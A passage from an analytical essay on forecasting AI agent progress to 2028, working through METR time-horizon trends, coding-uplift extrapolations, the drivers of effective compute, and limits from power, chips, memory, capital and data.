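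The measurements are also too imprecise to rule out much. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, includes the middle prediction. If Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its own interval, even the seven-month trend would predict six hours, which is within the Opus interval. The backtest is evidence against relying on the seven-month trend alone, but it can't show whether a doubling time of 89 or 131 days is the better guess for 2028.

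### Exponential, faster or levelling off

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time. It could instead shrink, bending the line on METR's logarithmic chart upwards, or lengthen as capability approaches a ceiling. The table compares three curves for the 16-hour agent, all starting with a doubling time of about four months.

| Curve | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
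|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: every doubling takes 4 months | 45 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Faster than exponential: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 47 hours | 167 hours | 6,600 hours |
| Levelling off: S-shaped, with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 44 hours | 115 hours | 510 hours |

After a year, the highest curve's value is less than 1.5 times the lowest's, while the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, so a single model's result is unlikely to show which curve is right. Results from many models would narrow the uncertainty, but only a handful of models set records each year. The curves are about 13 times apart after two years, but by then the forecast period is over.

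The doublings on the second curve take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, each 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many of them add up to only 40 months, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon in April 2030. An infinite horizon would mean that the agent succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, which isn't necessarily absurd. But the shrinking doubling time makes any date several years out extremely sensitive to the 10% figure, which nobody has measured well.

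Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the usual argument for a curve of this kind: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. A reader objects in a comment under the article that people don't work like this, since a junior developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a project with a million lines of code. The AI Futures Project takes a position between the two, treating steady exponential growth as the default for now and expecting faster growth close to the Automated Coder.

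Todd was trying to explain why Anthropic's Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in only two. He considered four explanations, each of which implies a different future:

- If the result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, the next models should return to the old line.
- If Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute, it had brought forward later progress and slower growth should follow.
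- If the model had picked up general skills for long tasks, the curve should keep bending upwards.
- The same should happen if AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd thought the first two most plausible but couldn't exclude any of them, since one new model looks the same under all four.

Later data made it less plausible that Mythos was a one-off jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Public models alone still fit that explanation, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Including them also raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outside forecasters may therefore notice a change in the trend months after the company's own staff do.

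A plateau can be just as misleading. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 on its release in March 2023, and nearly a year later the record was 126.5, set by Claude 3 Opus. Epoch calculated these scores afterwards, but a forecaster who had them in February 2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress was levelling off. Two years later the record was 156.2. The short window that did so well in the backtest would have projected a gain of less than one point over those two years, when the actual gain was about 30.

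### A cross-check with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The index also offers a way to check the time-horizon trend against a wider set of tests. The AI Futures Project put its growth at 15 points a year in August 2026. With Naam's five points per doubling, a ratio that also held roughly when Epoch AI launched the index, the calculation is

15 points a year ÷ 5 points per doubling = 3 doublings a year

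or one every four months. With Epoch's own 14 points a year, the doubling time is 130 days, almost identical to METR's fit for models since 2023. Both are far from the seven-month trend, and noticeably slower than the 89 days.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts got the five-point figure by comparing the index with METR's time horizons, so the two were bound to match over the period compared. The check mainly shows that the broader set of benchmarks has kept rising at a similar pace since then. Epoch also warns that although its index is linear, other quantities need not rise in step with it.

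Mythos provided a test of such conversions. AB Statistical Consulting, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, fitted METR's results to Anthropic's version of the index and found an almost perfect fit for the 50% horizon (R² above 0.99). From this kind of correlation, Todd expected Mythos to have an 80% horizon of about six hours. METR measured just over three hours for an early version. The conversion was off by about one doubling, or four months of progress, for a model only slightly beyond those used to fit it. A forecast for 2028 has to extend the same relationship over another six doublings.

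### From coding uplift to a date

A time horizon alone isn't enough to predict when AI will reach a milestone such as the Automated Coder, because nobody knows which horizon the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project points out that the milestone might not correspond to any finite horizon. In August 2026 the group therefore introduced a simpler calculation using coding uplift. The required uplift is easier to estimate, since a company would give up its human engineers only if AI provided nearly all of its coding capacity.

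The calculation extrapolates uplift minus one. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, and the model assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. It has three parameters, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- Coding uplift today: 2
- Doubling time of (uplift − 1): 5 months
- Uplift at the Automated Coder milestone: 20

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which gives

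5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

and, counting from mid-August 2026, an arrival in May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. Kokotajlo took a rough lower bound of 1.04 from METR's second trial with developers. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate is 1.7, which covers all the labour in AI research rather than coding alone.

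The five-month doubling time comes from the same kind of survey, adjusted by judgement. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and 4 with Mythos, which arrived about seven months later. The gain, meaning the uplift minus one, grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. But Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the group replaced its release date with the date when the trend would have reached the same level. This lengthens the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

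Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, though this wouldn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerated the gain by the same factor. The two surveys also aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

For the third parameter, the group's full model gives a median of 32. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because that model doesn't account for AI being less efficient than people at coding tasks.

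The next table changes one parameter at a time. The values of 7 months and 10 are illustrative, and the others come from the evidence above.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today 1.7 | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift today 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
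| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Required uplift 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift affects the date most, with 31 months between the results for its lowest and highest values. Most of that range comes from the figure of 1.04. Lowering uplift from 2 to 1.04 shrinks the gain from 1 to 0.04, which takes more than four extra doublings to make up. METR thought its trial underestimated the effect of AI, so the resulting date of April 2030 is closer to an outer limit than to a plausible central date. Without the 1.04 figure, the range shrinks to 11 months and the doubling time becomes the more important parameter. The waiting period changes by the same percentage as the doubling time. The required uplift matters least, because even a threshold of 39, which doubles the necessary gain from 19 to 38, would delay the milestone by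 only five months.

Kokotajlo's overall median in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* was November 2027, six months earlier than this calculation. The full model allows growth to accelerate as AI does more of the coding, and he moved its result forward by another month. Lifland's median was January 2030, which again included an allowance for unknown mistakes in the model.

The group was encouraged that extrapolations of uplift, revenue and time horizons produced similar dates for the Automated Coder. But the three aren't fully independent, because they all feed into the same model, with the same assumptions about how fast general capability grows, and the same few people chose the uncertain values. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple calculation before he set his uplift values.

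Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

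## Splitting the trend into its drivers

A trend has several causes, and it can continue only if they do. For example, developers of the leading language models have trained each generation for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. At the current pace, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. A chart of training compute doesn't show the limit approaching, because it looks the same whether growth comes from longer runs or more chips. A forecaster who splits the total into its parts can see that one is about to stop growing and ask whether the others will make up for it.

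The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs behind progress in the most capable models: compute, algorithms and data. A forecast about agents also has to cover reinforcement learning after pre-training (the first, longest stage of training, mostly on text), the compute an agent uses while it works, the software around the model, and the funding for all of these.

### Training compute and money

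Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. This is a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows about 25-fold in two years, or 16- to 36-fold using the ends of the interval.

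Training compute is the best-measured driver, but its average growth rate since 2020 can hide a recent change. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the record grew fivefold each year, it would reach about 5×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Developers often keep these figures secret, so a run of that size may exist. But Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

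The limit on training time could also slow the growth in training compute. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5 times a year to 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4), or from 25 times over two years to 13. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and removing a third on a logarithmic scale would leave only 2.9 times a year. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

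More chips require more money, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the growth rate of frontier training compute. The leading companies can outpace the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. If a company has 10% of the world's AI compute and grows its own compute 5 times a year while the total grows 2.5 times, its share doubles each year. It would reach 40% after two years and need more than the whole supply during the fourth. Well before then, its growth would depend on how fast the world can make chips.

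### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms and better data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3, and

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Estimates of this gain's growth range from about 3 to 60 times a year. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates 6 times a year. The highest comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The ranges in the table are 95% intervals for the first three rows and 80% intervals for the two personal estimates.

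| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress among the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress among the most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI | One author's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Catching up with older models, median | 16× | not given |
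| Scher | Catching up with older models, weighted average | 57× | not given |
| Scher | Personal forecast of catch-up over the next year | 20× | 2–200× |

Scher measured how quickly others can catch up by tracking the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach a fixed score on a set of benchmarks. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The catch-up rate is useful for a scenario about how soon smaller companies can copy today's best agent, but a scenario about the best agent of 2028 requires the rate at the frontier. That rate is harder to observe because nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods for comparison.

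Scher's two results also differ because of how he averaged. At one of his capability levels, the compute required fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, measured over only seven months. Leaving out that level would cut his weighted average from 57 to about 25, while the median would barely change. In the comments, a critic argued that the results depended on two models whose developers had used vast compute to make up for weak algorithms. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, which Scher thought quite likely.

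The result of Ho and colleagues depends on a different choice. They model a system's capability C as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual efficiency gain is

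e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Measured separately, the three generations give gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. The highest comes from LLaMA 3.1, which had the lowest k. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so more of the observed progress counts as algorithmic. Such estimates therefore include all progress that growth in compute doesn't explain, including progress from better training data. The Epoch AI essay argues that data may account for most of the gain.

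### Gains after pre-training

Any growth rate for reinforcement learning is less reliable than the one for training compute. Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too thin to establish a trend. Most of the available figures are for single steps. Early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10 times on science and mathematics tests, and other post-training techniques usually bring 5 to 30 times each. Anthropic has given a rate of 3 times a year, but calls it informal and doesn't explain it. Turning the first reasoning models' tenfold gain into an annual rate requires assuming that developers will find an equally large gain every year.

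Compute used while the model works can partly replace training compute. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cited experiments with the board game Hex in which about 16 times more compute during play had the same effect as 10 times more in training. He reasoned that if language models worked similarly, letting them think 10,000 times longer might be worth a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute. The recent jump in AI use by OpenAI's researchers suggests that compute used during work can grow very fast, though part of the jump may come from running more agents rather than giving each one more compute.

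Agent software includes the tools a model can use and the program that lets it plan, act and check its work. Aschenbrenner reported that post-training raised the success rate of systems built on the same GPT-4 base model from 5% to 20% on METR's agent tasks, and that further post-training and better agent software raised it to nearly 40%. These gains are large, but a rise in the percentage of tasks solved is hard to convert into a multiple of compute.

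Adding these drivers to a forecast can also count the same progress twice. Ho and colleagues, like Scher, used the scores of finished models, many of which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Multiplying their rates by a further factor of 10 for reasoning would count part of the gain from that training again. A rate for pre-training alone, such as the 2024 study's threefold gain per year, can be combined with a separate post-training estimate.

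### Adding up the drivers

To get the growth of effective compute, a forecaster multiplies the yearly factors:

| Assumption | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 15× | 225× |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 6× | 30× | 30× | 900× |
| Compute 5×, then 2.5×; algorithms 3× | 15× | 7.5× | about 112× |

The third row halves the growth factor for compute in the second year, to the current growth rate of chip sales. This halves the final total, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress.

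Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms. Over two years, the interval for training compute gives growth of 16 to 36 times, a spread of about a factor of 2. The Epoch AI essay's range for algorithmic progress, 2 to 50 times a year, gives growth of 4 to 2,500 times over the same period.

The multiplication also assumes that the drivers are independent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements predicted that a model with all of them would be 21.7 times as efficient as the old design, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

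They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network at different amounts of compute. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3×10¹⁶. An innovation whose advantage grows with scale keeps producing "algorithmic progress" for years after its invention because developers train larger models. The team attributes 88% of the gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

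In that case, a slowdown in compute would also slow the measured progress of algorithms. Growth of 2.5 times is 57% of growth of 5 times on a logarithmic scale. If all algorithmic gains depended on scale, their rate in the second year would fall from 3 to about 1.9, and the total in the third row from 112 to about 70. This is an extreme case, and the evidence for it comes from small models. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and their results were extrapolated to 10²³. Better data could also keep raising efficiency without more compute. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a separate review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A range of 70 to 112 is therefore a more sensible estimate for the slowdown than 112 alone.

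### Aschenbrenner's count and Delisle's audit

Aschenbrenner popularized this accounting as "counting the OOMs". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so tripling is about half an order. Counting in orders lets forecasters add the growth from each driver instead of multiplying it. Aschenbrenner estimated half an order a year for compute and another half for algorithms, and projected both over the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. Those rates give a total of four orders, but his best guess was about five, or 100,000 times, within a range of three to six. His best guess was therefore about ten times higher than the trends he cited would give.

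He put tools, reasoning and other post-training gains into a third category, "unhobbling". He thought these gains were roughly as large as those from compute but hard to put on the same scale, and left them out of the five orders of magnitude. In an addendum, he describes the rise in spending and the specialisation of chips for AI as one-time gains and expects much slower progress after the early 2030s.

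Nathan Delisle audited the count driver by driver in June 2025, a year after its publication. He compared models' estimated training compute with a trend line that starts at GPT-4 and rises half an order of magnitude a year. Grok 3 had used about twice the trend value, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had used a third to a half of it. He judged the rate plausible, though several of the compute figures were speculative.

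For algorithms, Delisle multiplied published gains from better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), a more efficient model design and better data. The total was about 3.5 times with cautious values and about 10 times with optimistic ones. He converted this to 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of 0.5. But he treated the gains as 15 months of progress "since GPT-4", when 27 months had passed and some of his evidence dated from late 2024 or after. Over 27 months, the same multipliers give only 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. A reader objected that few of the optimisers advertised as offering large savings are used in big training runs. Multiplying the gains also ignores the overlap between them, a problem Gundlach and colleagues measured a few months later.

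For unhobbling, Delisle used a target of half an order of magnitude a year and found about 0.56, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9. He called this way of adding up gains unrigorous, so his audit supports the compute trend better than the other two. He also checked only whether the inputs were growing on schedule. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* instead graded the essay's major predictions and found three of eight on track in mid-2026 and one clearly wrong.

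### From effective compute to what agents can do

The weakest step is converting effective compute into capability. Aschenbrenner argued by analogy that the 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4 had taken models from preschooler to "smart high-schooler", so a similar increase should produce something like an expert. Forecasters can't tell from the count alone which tasks the next five orders of magnitude will make possible.

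Ho and colleagues offer a way to do the conversion with numbers. They fitted a line between their capability score and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, and found that the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C). Combined with their formula for capability, this gives

growth in time horizon = (growth in effective compute)^(3.69 × k)

With k at 0.168, the exponent is 0.62, so doubling effective compute makes the time horizon about 1.5 times as long. The hypothetical agent of December 2026 has a time horizon of 16 hours. Two years later, the horizon would be about 460 hours if effective compute grows 225-fold, about 1,100 hours if it grows 900-fold, and about 300 hours if it grows 112-fold.

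The 1,100 hours are close to the 1,024 that a four-month doubling time gives. This doesn't independently confirm the trend, because the algorithmic rate of 6 came from the same rise in scores that the trend describes. The next table shows how strongly the two are linked. It uses the k and the algorithmic rate that Ho and colleagues found for different generations of LLaMA, with compute growing fivefold a year.

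| Basis for k | k | Algorithms per year | Effective compute, two years | Time horizon, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 400× | 83× |
| Average of three generations | 0.168 | 6× | 900× | 68× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 10,000× | 59× |

Effective compute differs by a factor of 25 between the rows, but the time horizon differs by a factor of only 1.4. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress comes with a lower estimate of how much a given increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon, and the two nearly cancel out. If a forecaster takes the two estimates from different sources, they may not cancel out. For example, combining the 20 times from the last row with the k from the first would make the time horizon grow about 900-fold, to more than 14,000 hours.

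Even a consistent pair of values relies on old evidence. The LLaMA models used to estimate k date from 2024 or earlier and aren't reasoning models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that new algorithms could change k. Like the conversions from the ECI, the fit would also have to hold far beyond its data, and it gives a horizon for benchmark tasks rather than real work.

The split is more useful for estimating what happens when one driver changes. If compute grows only 2.5 times in the second year, the time horizon reaches 300 hours instead of 460, about three months behind schedule. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on scale and slows too, the delay is about five months.

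## Estimating the brakes

If growth in training compute halves in 2028, the successors of the 16-hour agent will run about three months behind schedule. Whether it halves depends on power stations, chip factories and budgets. A forecaster can put a rough date on each of these limits in four steps:

1. State the quantity that limits growth, in units that somebody counts, such as gigawatts or chips.
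2. Find the supply today.
3. Work out how fast supply can grow, given how long it takes to build more.
4. Calculate when demand will meet supply.

If demand D grows by a factor g_D a year and supply S by a factor g_S, they meet after

t = ln(S / D) / ln(g_D / g_S)

years. The third step needs the most care. Anything that takes more than two years to build, and that nobody has started, can't add to supply before December 2028.

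A brake that would take effect only after a two-year scenario ends doesn't belong in it, but the text should mention the omission. For example, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) describes a "latency wall", where delays in passing data between chips would cap training runs at 3×10³⁰ FLOP or more. If the largest run in December 2026 uses 5×10²⁷ FLOP and the record grows fivefold a year, developers will reach that level around the end of 2030.

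### A worked example: running the agents

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has figures for all four steps. The limited quantity is tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Epoch AI modelled how many tokens per second 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce in late 2025 with a large open model. The answer was 20 billion for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 500 million for the long ones typical of agents, which read far more text before they answer. Epoch AI put demand between 200 million and 4 billion. Demand was growing about 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, which gives these dates:

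| Type of request | Demand of 200 million | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Short | spring 2030 | mid-2027 |
| Medium | early 2029 | spring 2026 |
| Long | late 2026 | already exceeded |

The dates vary mainly because the demand estimates differ by a factor of 20. Long agent requests are closest to the limit in either column. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Supply has grown faster than the model assumed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the mid-2027 date moves to early 2028.

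Epoch AI expects that reaching this limit would raise the price of the best models and lead everyday users to switch to smaller ones, so a scenario for 2027 should assume that the best agents will be expensive.

### Power and grid connections

The 2024 study forecast that power would be the first limit on training. The relevant quantity is the power available, in gigawatts (GW), at sites ready to use it. The lead time depends on how a company gets the power.

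| Started in December 2026 | Lead time | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 12 to 18 months, under 2 years for the largest | by late 2028 |
| Gas or solar plant | under 2 years | by late 2028 |
| Transformer | up to 2 years | by December 2028 |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | over 4 years | 2031 |
| Transmission line | 8 to 10 years | mid-2030s |

The times for plants and transformers come from the 2024 study, and the time for the largest sites comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The four-year figure is a median from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions*. The last two rows fall outside the forecast period, so any extra power companies decide on now has to come from existing grid connections or their own new plants.

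The US grid is growing too slowly to meet data centres' demand alone. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites the insurance broker Howden, which found that power to US data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2%. Data centres took about 5% of that capacity in 2025. To stay at 5% until 2030, they would need up to 110 GW from outside the grid, or 22 GW a year. Howden considers 110 GW unlikely. For comparison, the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year for all users in the 2000s, according to the 2024 study.

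Many projects are also late. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late and that Sightline Climate expected delays for 30% to 50% of those due in 2026. That estimate may have been optimistic. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) gives Sightline's figures of at least 16 GW due by the end of the year and only about 5 GW under construction. Since data centers take at least 12 months to build, more than two thirds of that capacity should be late. Sightline's estimate may be lower because it counted projects rather than gigawatts, and small sites are quicker to finish. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labour and local opposition as further causes of delay.

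Average delays don't show whether the largest training run will get its power, though. Epoch AI's 2024 method allows a rough estimate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4×10²⁵ FLOP, using chips and equipment that needed 27 megawatts. Fivefold growth a year leads to about 1.25×10²⁹ FLOP in December 2028, some 3,100 times as much. The power needed grows less than that because chips do more work per watt (1.28 times a year), a more compact number format doubles efficiency, and a nine-month run spreads the work over 3.75 times as many days as Meta's 72. Together these save a factor of about 22, so

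27 MW × 3,100 / 22 ≈ 3.8 GW

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site Amazon built for Anthropic, one of the largest, has about 1.1 GW. If that is close to today's record and the trend continues, the record will reach 5.8 GW in December 2028. But a nine-month training run ending that December would have to start in March, when the record would be only 3.1 GW. Waiting for a large enough site would delay the run by about three months. A company could also split the run between two sites, which the 2024 study described as technically feasible.

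The scenario should therefore treat power as a delay of a few months. If all large sites opened six months late, the record at any given date would be a third lower, and a company that insisted on a single site would be delayed by about nine months.

### Chips and memory

The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year now. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

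The leading developers' current share of this supply limits how long they can keep outgrowing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The table starts from a 25% share in mid-2025 and assumes that the world total grows 2.5-fold each year.

| Yearly growth of the three companies' compute | Share reaches 50% | Share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | spring 2029 | early 2033 |
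| 4× | end of 2026 | mid-2028 |
| 5× | mid-2026 | mid-2027 |

Google, Meta and thousands of other customers won't give up their chips, so the companies would have to slow down well before they reached 100% of the world's AI compute. If their compute grows 4- or 5-fold a year, this limit slows them within the forecast period, but if it grows 3-fold, a two-year scenario can leave the limit out. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute grows about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Compute itself probably grows faster, since each dollar buys more computing power every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that speeding up world production enough to avoid this limit would require dramatic economic changes.

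Chips are therefore the most important physical brake for 2027 and 2028, which is a good reason to use the previous section's slower compute growth rate starting sometime in 2027.

Memory may be the tightest part of chip supply. The 2024 study named two bottlenecks, the packaging that joins processors to their memory and the high-bandwidth memory itself. It cited one analyst firm's forecast that memory volume would grow 45% a year until 2028. Nvidia's GB300 systems carry about 54% more memory per rack than the GB200 and do 50% more computation in the low-precision arithmetic used to run models. With 45% more memory, Nvidia could build slightly fewer GB300 racks than it had built GB200 racks, and total computing power would rise only about 1.4-fold. Sales grew 2.5-fold a year, so memory makers must have found supply that the forecast didn't include.

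They did so partly by converting production lines. The 2024 study describes manufacturers moving capacity from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, and Sims reports higher prices for PCs and game consoles as a result. Converting lines is quicker than building a factory, but it works only while there are enough lines left to convert. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two thirds of AI chips' component costs by May 2026, which could reflect scarcity or simply more memory per chip. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that TSMC's customers were still asking for more.

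### Capital spending against revenue

Companies can spend what they earn plus what investors and lenders will advance them, so their money isn't limited by grid-connection queues or factory output the way power and chips are. They also have to buy much of their capacity before they know what demand will be.

Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, their spending can grow faster than their cash flow only if they draw on savings, borrow or issue new shares. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, a growth rate of about 60% a year. If that rate continues and cash flow grows 20% a year (an illustrative figure), by late 2028 the five companies would need savings,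 borrowing or new shares to fund about 43% of their spending.

For a single developer, the trend becomes implausible at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If that spending grew 4-fold a year, it would reach $640 billion a year in autumn 2028, nearly two thirds of what the world now invests in AI annually. Revenue would have to grow at a similar pace, or investors would have to trust that it soon would.

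Opinions differ on whether money is already a constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital as the main bottleneck. These companies sell computing power and have to finance it first. Both can be right, because a developer with fast-growing revenue may get credit that a smaller supplier doesn't.

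In a scenario, I would have capital limit progress only in 2028, and only if revenue growth disappoints. That limit could take effect suddenly, because investors can change their minds in a week, whereas a power shortage builds up over years.

### Training data, a brake announced early

The predicted shortage of text is a good test of the procedure. In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, about 30 times as many. Developers usually scale a model's size along with its data, so 30 times more data supports about 30 × 30 = 900 times more compute, or up to 8×10²⁸ FLOP. If compute kept growing at its 2024 rate, developers would reach this "data wall" around 2029.

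A two-year scenario written in August 2024 should therefore have left out the data wall. Including it would have meant predicting a slowdown in a period when the record ECI score was rising faster than before. But the estimate hasn't been proved wrong, because the date it gives hasn't arrived. The largest known training run used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and the limit is 160 times that.

For a scenario written now, the date when training runs reach the data limit depends on how large unpublished runs are. At fivefold growth a year, runs reach it in autumn 2028 if the largest run in December 2026 uses 5×10²⁷ FLOP, or in early 2030 if the largest still uses 5×10²⁶. Developers can also raise the limit by having models write new training material and keeping only what passes a check, and Epoch AI thought images and video could roughly triple the available data.

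Epoch AI tentatively estimated that generating such synthetic data would take about as much compute as the training itself. That would double the compute needed, causing a delay of about five months at the current growth rate. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If the checks are unreliable, quality may stop improving however much compute a developer uses.

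Instead of text, reinforcement learning needs environments, which consist of tasks an agent can attempt and a way to grade the results. Based on METR's costs, paying programmers $50 an hour to work through 1,000 tasks of 160 hours each would cost about $8 million, which is very little compared with Anthropic's compute bill. It would also take about 80 skilled people a year to do the 160,000 hours of work. Companies can manage that for software. It is harder for research projects whose value only becomes clear months later, so forecasters might assume that agents will improve more slowly at those than at coding.

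### Compute for experiments, a brake underrated

The 2024 study assumed that a developer could devote about 80% of its computing power to training a new model. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for users. If only a third goes to training, the largest possible run is 2.4 times smaller, and runs of a given size arrive six to seven months later. The comparison is rough, because the 80% refers to one company at the start of a large run and the third is an average for the industry. But it shows that a forecaster can overestimate the size of the next model even with a correct estimate of the world's chip supply.

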